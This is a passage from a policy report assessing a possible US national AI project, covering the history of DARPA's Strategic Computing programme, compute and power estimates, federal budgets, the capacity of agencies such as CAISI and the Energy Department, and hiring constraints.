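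She also predicted that AI researchers would lose political influence, even though employee protests at technology companies were in the news at the time. This is harder to check because there is no agreed measure of researchers' influence. If she is right, a government that wanted to direct frontier AI would meet less resistance from the people who build it than the NSA met from cryptographers.

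### Strategic Computing

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA ran a programme whose stated aim was machine intelligence. It cost about $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned. The planners imagined computers that would carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. Japan had just begun its own national project on intelligent computers, which helped DARPA win support in Congress.

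Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chips and tools at the bottom would make faster computers possible, these would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. His boss, Robert Cooper, knew that Congress and the armed forces would want products with deadlines, so he added three military applications. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, these were robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Kahn wanted to follow the research wherever it led, but Cooper's applications depended on particular breakthroughs happening on schedule.

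DARPA did not achieve the breakthroughs that mattered most. It had high hopes for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. It wanted a general version that could work in any field, but researchers could not get the separate parts to work together. Computer vision also disappointed, because no program could consistently turn camera data into a coherent picture of the scene. The self-driving vehicle needed computer vision to see the road, so DARPA cancelled the project. It also cancelled the pilot's associate. By the early 1990s the agency had stopped talking about machine intelligence and was spending the money on faster computers.

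Some parts of the programme worked well. By late 1989, a speech program called Sphinx could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, almost as fast as people spoke. The Navy used two of the programme's planning systems. In 1990 the military used another, called DART, to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's help in the Gulf War justified everything the programme had spent on AI, but do not say how anyone worked that out.

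The programme's computers also came close to the speed the planners had wanted. In May 1991, an Intel machine that DARPA had helped fund reached 8.6 billion arithmetic operations a second, but this speed did not lead to machine intelligence. One explanation is that the target was far too low. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second is more than 100,000 times faster than that whole machine.

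Weak management made matters worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985, and their successors kept reorganising it. But Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have succeeded. They argue that Apollo's managers had every component in hand or within reach and needed to make them work together, whereas Strategic Computing depended on inventions that nobody had yet made. A later review essay, *ARPA and SCI*, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature.

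DARPA also missed two opportunities that look obvious now. The first was a line of research, then called the new connectionism, that modelled computers on the connections between brain cells. It influenced DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in the late 1980s and then fell out of favour, but today's frontier models descend from the same idea. The second was computer networking. DARPA had funded much of the early work behind the internet, but a manager kept networking out of Strategic Computing, and the National Science Foundation took over the government's leading role. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen wonders what might have happened if the programme had backed networking instead of AI, and notes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money.

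These failures occurred even though DARPA's managers worked hard and included some of the best computer scientists in the country. Kahn, for example, had helped design the internet's basic rules. But they could not tell which approach to AI would succeed. A federal project today would have a great advantage over 1983 because it would start with a method that already works. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend on that method and how much on alternatives that look unpromising. The history of the new connectionism suggests they should keep some money for the alternatives.

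### Comparing the cases

| | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed | Public-key cryptography | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge lay | NASA and its contractors | Mostly drug companies, with some government scientists | The NSA and British intelligence, then universities and firms | Universities and small firms |
| Who owned the result | The government | The companies | Inventors, firms and the public | Mostly the firms and universities, with some military systems |
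| Civilian demand | Almost none | Enormous | Small at first, then enormous | Modest |
| Agency expertise | High | High in testing and buying, lower in delivery | Very high | High, but managers kept changing |
| What happened | It met its goal on time | Three authorised vaccines within ten months | The NSA delayed the spread of strong encryption but could not stop it | It missed machine intelligence but produced useful parts |

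Expertise alone does not explain the outcomes. The NSA probably knew more about its subject than any other agency in the table, but it still failed to hold back encryption, because customers wanted it. Demand for vaccines helped Warp Speed because the government and the public had the same goal. Civilian demand for frontier AI is huge, and companies hold most of the knowledge. An agency that wants more or better AI can use that demand much as Warp Speed did. One that wants to restrict AI will face some of the NSA's problems, although its control over chips gives it a better chance.

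Apollo and Warp Speed also had targets that outsiders could check and that scientists had good reason to think were achievable. Strategic Computing had a vague target and depended on solving several open problems at once. The success of a national AI project would therefore depend a good deal on how its founders defined the job. A contract for a model that finds most of the known flaws in a given set of programs would be more like Warp Speed's vaccine orders, while an instruction to build AGI would be more like DARPA's 1983 plan for Strategic Computing.

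### The missing failures

Supporters of a national AI project tend to cite well-known successes such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Far fewer people remember the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the government spent about $1 billion over 15 years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1993 it abandoned a giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending about $2 billion. Anyone who judges federal technology programmes by the famous ones will overestimate how often they succeed, an error known as selection bias.

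Failed programmes also tend to leave poorer records. Roland says a new office director at DARPA decided to cancel the contract for a history of its Strategic Computing programme. The director reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. The historians finished the book without DARPA's money and never gained full access to the agency's files. Congress did not demand an accounting of the programme either. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require one whenever it funds a project on that scale.

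They also suggest that DARPA fails on perhaps 85 percent of its attempts. They give no calculation for this rough figure, and it describes an agency that deliberately funds projects that are unlikely to succeed, so it does not imply that a national AI project has a 15 percent chance of success.

The four cases here can't provide a better estimate of the success rate, because they were chosen for their different outcomes. Even in a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible, by a standard statistical method, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

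Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calls Apollo the only successful example of a programme to land people on the Moon. Artemis, NASA's attempt to return, has much less money. Dreier puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with a projected $105 billion for Artemis from 2017 to its first landing. We can learn from Apollo how NASA reached the Moon when money was plentiful, but very little about how it would do on an ordinary budget.

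Leung's thesis has a related problem, because she chose technologies that became important enough to fit her definition. A promising technology that the government stifled early on, or that companies lost interest in, would probably not be among her cases. Her model may therefore describe how states treat technologies that succeed, but miss those that early control kept from succeeding.

To get a real base rate, a researcher would have to list every federal technology programme above a certain size, record the goals officials stated for each at the start, and compare them with the results. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as success. Strategic Computing failed to meet the goals of its original plan, but someone who asked only whether the government got useful technology for its billion dollars might well call it a success.

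## How much money, computing and electricity would a national project need?

The Apollo program and the Manhattan Project give a rough idea of how much the country will spend on a technology it badly wants. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a similar effort in AI could produce a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025. They do not predict or recommend such a project.

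### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Berg and Ho assume that the US government starts the project, that it combines private companies' chips and other AI resources in one programme, and that yearly spending on computing reaches the same share of gross domestic product (GDP) as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They also assume that money and political support are available, so that they can look for physical obstacles.

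They estimate that Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, a share equal to $122 billion in 2025. For Apollo they use NASA's whole budget, which peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. They assume that a national AI project would spend the larger sum every year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware.

The next step turns dollars into chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip that came out in 2022, gives 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second for each dollar, which works out at about $45,000 a chip. Berg and Ho expect a dollar to buy 30 percent more computing each year, so the three years of spending buy:

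0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second

About 17 million H100s could do the same work. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume that they reach only 40 percent of their theoretical speed. They also double the speed, because the chips can do much of the work with shorter, less precise numbers:

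1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho check their headline result against the chips that American companies would own anyway. From Nvidia's sales, they estimate that AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in 2025 and that buyers would add about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would be equivalent to 27 million H100s. They write that these chips would deliver about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the speed assumptions from their formula, the figure is closer to 1.8 × 10^29, which fits the headline result better.

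The two calculations give similar results because $244 billion a year is about what American companies were expected to spend on Nvidia hardware without a national project. The government would mostly be gathering chips that companies would have bought anyway.

The result depends most on the assumption that computing power is pooled. If the government spent the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of NASA's, the training run would be half as large. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would give a head start of about a year. They also assume that every chip would work on a single model for 100 days. If nine-tenths of the chips kept doing their present jobs, the run would be a tenth of the size.

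### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2027, when the average chip should be more efficient than an H100. New York City uses 5.7 GW on average.

This figure looks low. Epoch AI later estimated that the world's AI chips, equal to more than 15 million H100s, needed over 10 GW (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). At that rate, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 18 GW. Berg and Ho expect chips to become 40 percent more efficient each year, and two more years of that would bring the total down to about 9 GW. Part of the gap may come from the 40 percent speed assumption, which they list as an input to their power figure, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. A planner should probably allow for 9 to 18 GW.

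Electricity would cost much less than the chips. At $70 a megawatt-hour, 7.4 GW would cost about $4.5 billion a year, and 18 GW about $11 billion. The main difficulty is getting that much power to the right place in time.

### The same budget in late 2026

*Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (Richter, 2026) reports that the US economy was producing $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A project given 0.4 percent of that would get $132 billion a year, more than twice the Energy Department's whole annual budget of roughly $50 billion, which also has to pay for the Genesis Mission. The later revision in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is too small to change the $132 billion figure noticeably.

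The 0.4 percent share is the better guide to both precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* finds that each programme peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. Berg and Ho's higher share includes space work unrelated to the Moon landing, since Apollo got only $3.0 billion of the $4.5 billion NASA received in 1966. Each peak was also brief, although Chessen and Martell treat it as the annual cost of both programmes, so spending $132 billion a year for three years would be a bigger commitment than either programme.

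If a dollar now buys 30 percent more computing than in 2025, $132 billion would buy about 3 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. A federal project starting from nothing would need more than a year of spending to match what those three companies had a year ago.

### What companies already spend

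In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total rose to roughly $725 billion after their first-quarter results. By July it had reached as much as $745 billion, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026), and in October it slipped to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Even the lower end is more than five times the $132 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent $210 billion, an amount that a project with that annual budget would take 19 months to spend.

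Much of this money goes to things other than training frontier models. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. About 35 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to data centres, which can last for decades, and the rest to servers and networking equipment. Google splits its computing power between its AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Some of those customers are frontier developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

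No company publishes what share of its spending goes to training, but even a fifth of the four companies' combined spending would exceed the Manhattan Project's share.

Private spending could fall, however, and federal money would matter much more after a crash than during the present boom. The same four companies plus Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a November survey by Bank of America, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one big AI spender to announce a cut within six months. The bank itself expects spending to rise, to as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

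### What the government could add

Unlike any company, the government could perhaps make competing companies hand over their chips, within the legal limits on allocating them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so the five companies together owned the equivalent of about 14 million. On Berg and Ho's speed assumptions, those chips could complete a run of about 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, half of what they expected from a project at the end of 2027.

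In practice the pool would deliver much less. Nearly 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents come from its own TPU chips, which need different software from Nvidia's. H100-equivalents compare chips only by their top arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI warns that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses. The chips are also spread across many buildings, some abroad. During training they must keep exchanging updates to the weights, so fast chips wait for slow ones, and long distances lengthen the wait. Engineers can make distant sites exchange updates less often, but nobody has publicly shown that this works with millions of chips of different types.

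Most of these machines are also already in use. A 100-day run on all of them would shut down cloud services that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, so officials could realistically take only some of them.

A national project would have to compete with existing buyers for new chips. Google alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, so a new federal customer would have to wait behind other buyers or displace them. Berg and Ho also point out that a war over Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, might both persuade the government to start a national project and cut off the project's supply of chips.

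**Grid connections and power plants.** Berg and Ho think a determined government could find 7.4 GW. Power companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, though much of it was already meant for data centres. The project could take most of that capacity for about $8 billion, or it could expand sites under construction at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. To reach 7.4 GW, it would need about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity at Abilene or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's at Homer City.

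These shares depend heavily on the low power estimate. If the project needed 18 GW at one site, it would take about 9 percent of Texas's capacity or 28 percent of Pennsylvania's. Epoch AI found in earlier research that power plants above 3 GW have usually taken around five years to build. A federal priority order would move the project to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers, but it would not increase the number that factories produce that year.

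Spreading the chips over several sites makes it easier to find enough power. Oracle alone plans to have more than 10 GW of data-centre capacity by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Even rich companies have to wait for computing capacity, though. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered some of it late.

**Permits and federal land.** The federal government can speed up its own environmental reviews and its approval of interstate gas pipelines. States and local authorities make most of the other decisions, including where power plants and data centres may go. Federal land is plentiful, and using it avoids some local objections. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The Tennessee site, Oak Ridge, got its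 wartime power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that the government still owns. Data centres on federal land would still need electricity, however. A remote site would need new power lines and pipelines, and the authority's existing plants already serve millions of people.

Chessen and Martell note that China adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. They want a long-term national programme to build new power plants, especially nuclear ones. This makes sense for the 2030s, but new American reactors could not be built in time to help a project with a deadline in 2027 or 2028.

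**Guaranteed demand.** A supplier that doubles its factory takes a large risk, because the AI boom might end before the new capacity opens. The government could promise to buy the extra turbines, transformers or memory chips, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccines. This would help most with equipment that technology companies are reluctant to order themselves, for example because it pays off only after 15 years. It would also work slowly. An advanced chip factory takes several years to build and start up, so an order placed now would produce few extra chips before about 2030. Unless Congress provided the money in advance, suppliers might also doubt that a later Congress would honour the promise.

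### One training run or a lasting programme

A 100-day run is only the last stage of developing a model. Researchers first train many small models to find out which designs and data work, then do larger trial runs to catch problems that appear only at scale. Berg and Ho call these "derisking runs" and say their estimate leaves out the time these runs take. Some must happen in sequence because each depends on the results of the one before, so more chips would not shorten the schedule much. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A run 500 times the size of the largest previous one would need unusually careful trials.

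A finished model also needs chips to answer users' requests. OpenAI and Google earn money from this, which helps pay for the next model. A secret federal project would have few customers, so taxpayers would bear the whole cost. If the project served the military and civilian agencies, it would have fewer chips left for training.

The last row of the table shows how much the split of chips matters. It assumes that a project started in 2027 and gave a third of its chips to its main run, a third to experiments and a third to users. This split is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies knows the right one.

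| Case | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's budget of $244 billion a year for three years | 17 million | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| All the US chips Berg and Ho expected by the end of 2027, pooled | 27 million | 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chips that five US companies owned at the end of 2025, pooled | 14 million | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| $132 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, all on one run | 12 million | 8 × 10^28 FLOP |
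| The same budget, with a third of the chips on the run | 4 million | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |

A training run of 3 × 10^28 FLOP would use about 70 times as much computation as Grok 3's. But if the largest private runs grow fourfold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, a company would reach that size in early 2028, well before the federal project had finished buying its chips. To lead, the government would have to spend several times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP or take over chips that companies already own.

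A national project would also have to keep paying to replace its hardware. Google expects servers to last six years, while Berg and Ho write off the value of chips over four. Spending $132 billion a year for three years would buy about $317 billion of hardware, which would cost between $53 billion and $79 billion a year to replace on those schedules. The new chips would be faster than the old ones, but replacements would take up 40 to 60 percent of the annual budget. The Manhattan Project and Apollo offer no precedent for such sustained spending. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for both fell almost as quickly as it had risen.

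## Do federal agencies have the people and laboratories to do it?

A federal AI project needs skilled staff as well as chips and electricity. The government might want these people to train, evaluate, or buy models, or to direct the companies that build them. It is best prepared to buy models and least prepared to train them.

| Job | Agency best placed | Money | People | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
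| Training | Energy Department | About $468 million for Genesis work in a Senate draft | Mostly contractor staff at 17 laboratories | No experience of training a frontier model |
| Evaluating | CAISI | $10 million a year | Perhaps 20 to 35, judging by its budget | Staff and a permanent director |
| Buying | Pentagon | $1.07 trillion for all defence spending in a Senate draft | A very large purchasing workforce | Specialists who can check a seller's claims |
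| Directing | Energy Department | The same Genesis money | Officials who supervise the laboratories' contractors | Engineers who could overrule a company's own |

### What the Genesis Mission does

The Genesis Mission is the best test of what the Energy Department can do with AI. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs it. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

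The mission is building the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. A team looking for a new battery material, for example, might ask a model to propose compounds, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer, make a few in a laboratory and feed the results back to the model. Gil says teams have brought hundreds of datasets up to standard, but that the rest need a huge amount of work before AI can use them and many scientific instruments still need upgrading.

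Scientists want to take part. Gil told Axios that by June 2026 the Department of Energy had received more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times as many as for its next largest call (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July it selected 278 projects, about one in eighteen of the proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run.

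In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the larger ones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion device, and Fermilab, a physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that can survive in space and in extreme cold.

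These projects give scientists practice in using AI but give the department little practice in training frontier models. A few other awards come closer to doing that. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories, including $30 million for work on scientific AI models at Argonne National Laboratory. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about four times the Argonne award every day.

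### Who pays for Genesis, and who supplies its models

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. FedScoop does not say how much of the agencies' money is new or how many years it covers, so the total could include research they already planned to fund.

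The companies are mostly giving products and services, not cash. Their pledges include computing time, access to models, and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. A company that values these at its normal prices can pledge a large sum while spending much less. The pledges have still grown quickly, from about $800 million in July, and the mission's consortium of outside organisations has grown from about 40 members to 70.

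Genesis research teams use the department's supercomputers, but they also rely on advanced models and software from industry partners. A supplier could retire a model halfway through a three-year project, or raise its price once the donated tokens ran out. The government could also cut off scientists' access to a model overnight if the Commerce Department repeated its June directive on Fable 5.

The department might reduce this dependence by running models whose weights it holds. In August it invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which could help if it produces models good enough to replace the companies' own. For now, the largest federal effort to do science with AI is a good customer of frontier developers and does not compete with them.

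### What Congress did

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices, which is 39 percent of what the White House wanted for the one office. That amount is less than 1 percent of the $54.2 billion the draft would give the whole department, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

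Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He has an interest in saying so because he wants a bigger budget, but the number of rejected proposals supports his claim. He also wants Congress to pass a law establishing the mission, which so far exists only by presidential order. He has denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

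No full-year budget for the Energy Department had become law by early December. The department was operating under a stopgap law that keeps spending at roughly the previous year's level until 11 December. In late November, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. Talks had stalled over total defence spending, demands to end funding for the war in Iran, and a contest for the Senate Democratic leadership, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

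With days to go, negotiators in Congress were still discussing another stopgap of about three months, until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That would hold Genesis near its old funding level for half the fiscal year and leave the decision to the new Democratic majorities. Such a delay is an annoyance for a science programme, but a project competing with a company that can raise $10 billion in a few weeks could hardly work that way.

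### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI is the best-placed agency to evaluate models, because its tests cover more kinds of danger than the NSA's.

Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Only $55 million of that was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

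NIST's budget papers give no headcount for the office, but IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. IFP puts the cost of each employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then another 18 percent for contractors and computing. On that basis, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The staff have to test models from at least five developers, follow Chinese AI and write technical standards.

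IFP thinks CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of the work the administration has given it, and $84 million to do all of it. The larger sum would pay for about 185 people. IFP is campaigning for more funding, and it based its estimates partly on conversations with AI evaluation organisations, which have a similar interest. But the British government already spends about $80 million a year on its equivalent office, so $84 million is not extravagant. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI evaluation the same share of its total budget as Britain does. This comparison is weaker, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries.

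The White House's 2027 budget would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The same budget would cut total funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $844 million to $729 million.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI by law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase, according to FedScoop. Even if the bill became law, it would only permit the spending, and the appropriations committees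 would still have to provide the money.

More money would not solve the office's leadership problem. Chris Fall became director after Burns was dismissed in April, then resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since July (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The office has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

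Evaluation is also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press, in the report La Nación published, that older tests check only whether an AI agent got the right final result, such as a correctly booked flight. An evaluator has to examine every step to find out whether the agent did something harmful along the way. IFP makes a similar point about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which can run to hundreds of pages. Other AI systems can do some of this reading, but a person still has to decide whether to trust those systems.

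### Buying models and directing companies

The Pentagon has more purchasing power than any other agency. The Senate's draft defence bill would give it $1.072 trillion. Most of that would go on salaries, weapons and maintenance, but the rest could pay for a great deal of AI. However, the government does not have enough specialists across its agencies to judge what it is buying.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities, banks and hospitals defend their networks, shows that an agency can have money and still be unprepared. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, although its job is to help defend those networks against such models. By then it had lost about a third of its workforce to lay-offs, buyouts and early retirement. It has since hired more than 200 people and expects more than 400 others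 to join, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

Other agencies are rebuilding too. A recruitment programme called the US Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies to secure government systems. But at a House hearing reported by PYMNTS, members said the government had lost nearly 500 technology employees. If both figures are right, the programme has roughly replaced the people who left.

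Agencies could share the specialists they have. Under the Economy Act, one agency can pay another for work, so the Pentagon could hire CAISI to check a model before signing a contract. IFP suggests this as temporary funding for CAISI. It would also help the Pentagon, because a buyer that relies on the seller's own test results is in a poor position to bargain.

The Energy Department has the most relevant experience in directing companies' work. It has supervised contractor-run laboratories for decades, and through Genesis it coordinates other agencies, universities and companies. But the consortium's members joined because they expected to benefit, and Gil has not had to order OpenAI to abandon a product or Google to hand over chips it had promised to a customer. A national project would involve many such orders. The official giving them would need engineers like those NASA had during Apollo,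 who could tell a real technical objection from an excuse.

The White House would probably want to make the largest decisions itself, but it has few technical staff. Congress funds the Office of Science and Technology Policy through a single account and authorises its staff numbers each year, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). The shortage of technical staff may be why the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, though a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. If CAISI has between 22 and 33 employees, the move would give the White House more advisers but weaken the government's main team of evaluators by removing about a tenth of its staff.

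### Pay, hiring and clearance

The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 a year in 2025. Meta has offered some researchers more than $100 million, according to Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted in Marginal Revolution (2026). Very few people get such offers, so the pay gap is smaller for everyone else. But no agency can offer anything comparable to the shares that researchers may own in their companies.

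Garicano and Grimm's main point is that Meta is also spending $125 billion on chips this year and still failing to catch up with the leaders. They were warning Europe, but the point applies equally to Washington. Even if a government managed to match Meta's salaries, it might not get a team that could match OpenAI's.

Federal hiring is slow as well. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that CISA needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance. A frontier developer can hire someone as soon as both sides agree, and most of its jobs need no government clearance. If federal hiring takes a year, the model an employee was hired to work on could be obsolete before they start.

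Requiring clearances also rules out many of the best candidates, because the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. The economist Tyler Cowen notes that foreigners make up a significant share of the leading companies' best researchers. A secret project would have to do without most of them, wait for them to become citizens, or make exceptions.

Several special arrangements relax these limits:

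- NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary maximum, and it can use "excepted service" rules to hire outside the normal competition. A Senate bill would extend its authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).
- Agencies can borrow people. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and CAISI takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.
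- A proposed law called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships at NIST. CAISI might then depend on money from the industry it tests.
- National laboratories run by contractors do not use the civil service pay scale, and they can employ foreign scientists on unclassified work. The Energy Department still pays the bill, so the laboratories cannot offer whatever they like.

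CAISI could use these routes to find several dozen good evaluators, many of whom would accept lower pay for work they thought important. A federal laboratory would find it much harder to recruit several hundred experienced model builders. The government could avoid this problem by contracting with a frontier developer, whose researchers would keep their employer, salaries and shares while the government paid for the project. The shortage of people is therefore a strong practical reason for the government to direct a company's work instead of trying to build a rival laboratory.

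### Could AI replace the missing staff?

In June 2026, after the Commerce Department's directive took Fable 5 offline, Cowen listed limits on the government's power over AI companies in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. He wrote that the government needs the main companies to stay in business, wants their stock market listings to go reasonably well, and has to stay ahead of China. It also has to issue rules that it can enforce, and he thought a rule restricting a model to US citizens was unenforceable. He added that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively".

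Cowen did not explain the fifth point, but the argument for it is mostly about federal pay and hiring. The researchers could resign on the day of the takeover, and the government would struggle to replace them. Officials also have little experience with the technology. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compared the Fable episode to a government that had never regulated medicines suddenly banning a promising cancer drug.

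Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, replied that automated researchers could remove this limit. If AI systems did the research, the state could seize a laboratory's weights and computers and continue the work without the staff, so resignations would matter much less.

The companies' figures give Curran some support. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. But those figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful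 four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

An outside test found a similar limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and newer models have come out since. Meta's pay offers also suggest such a limit, because a company with $125 billion to spend on chips would not offer anyone $100 million for a job that software could do.

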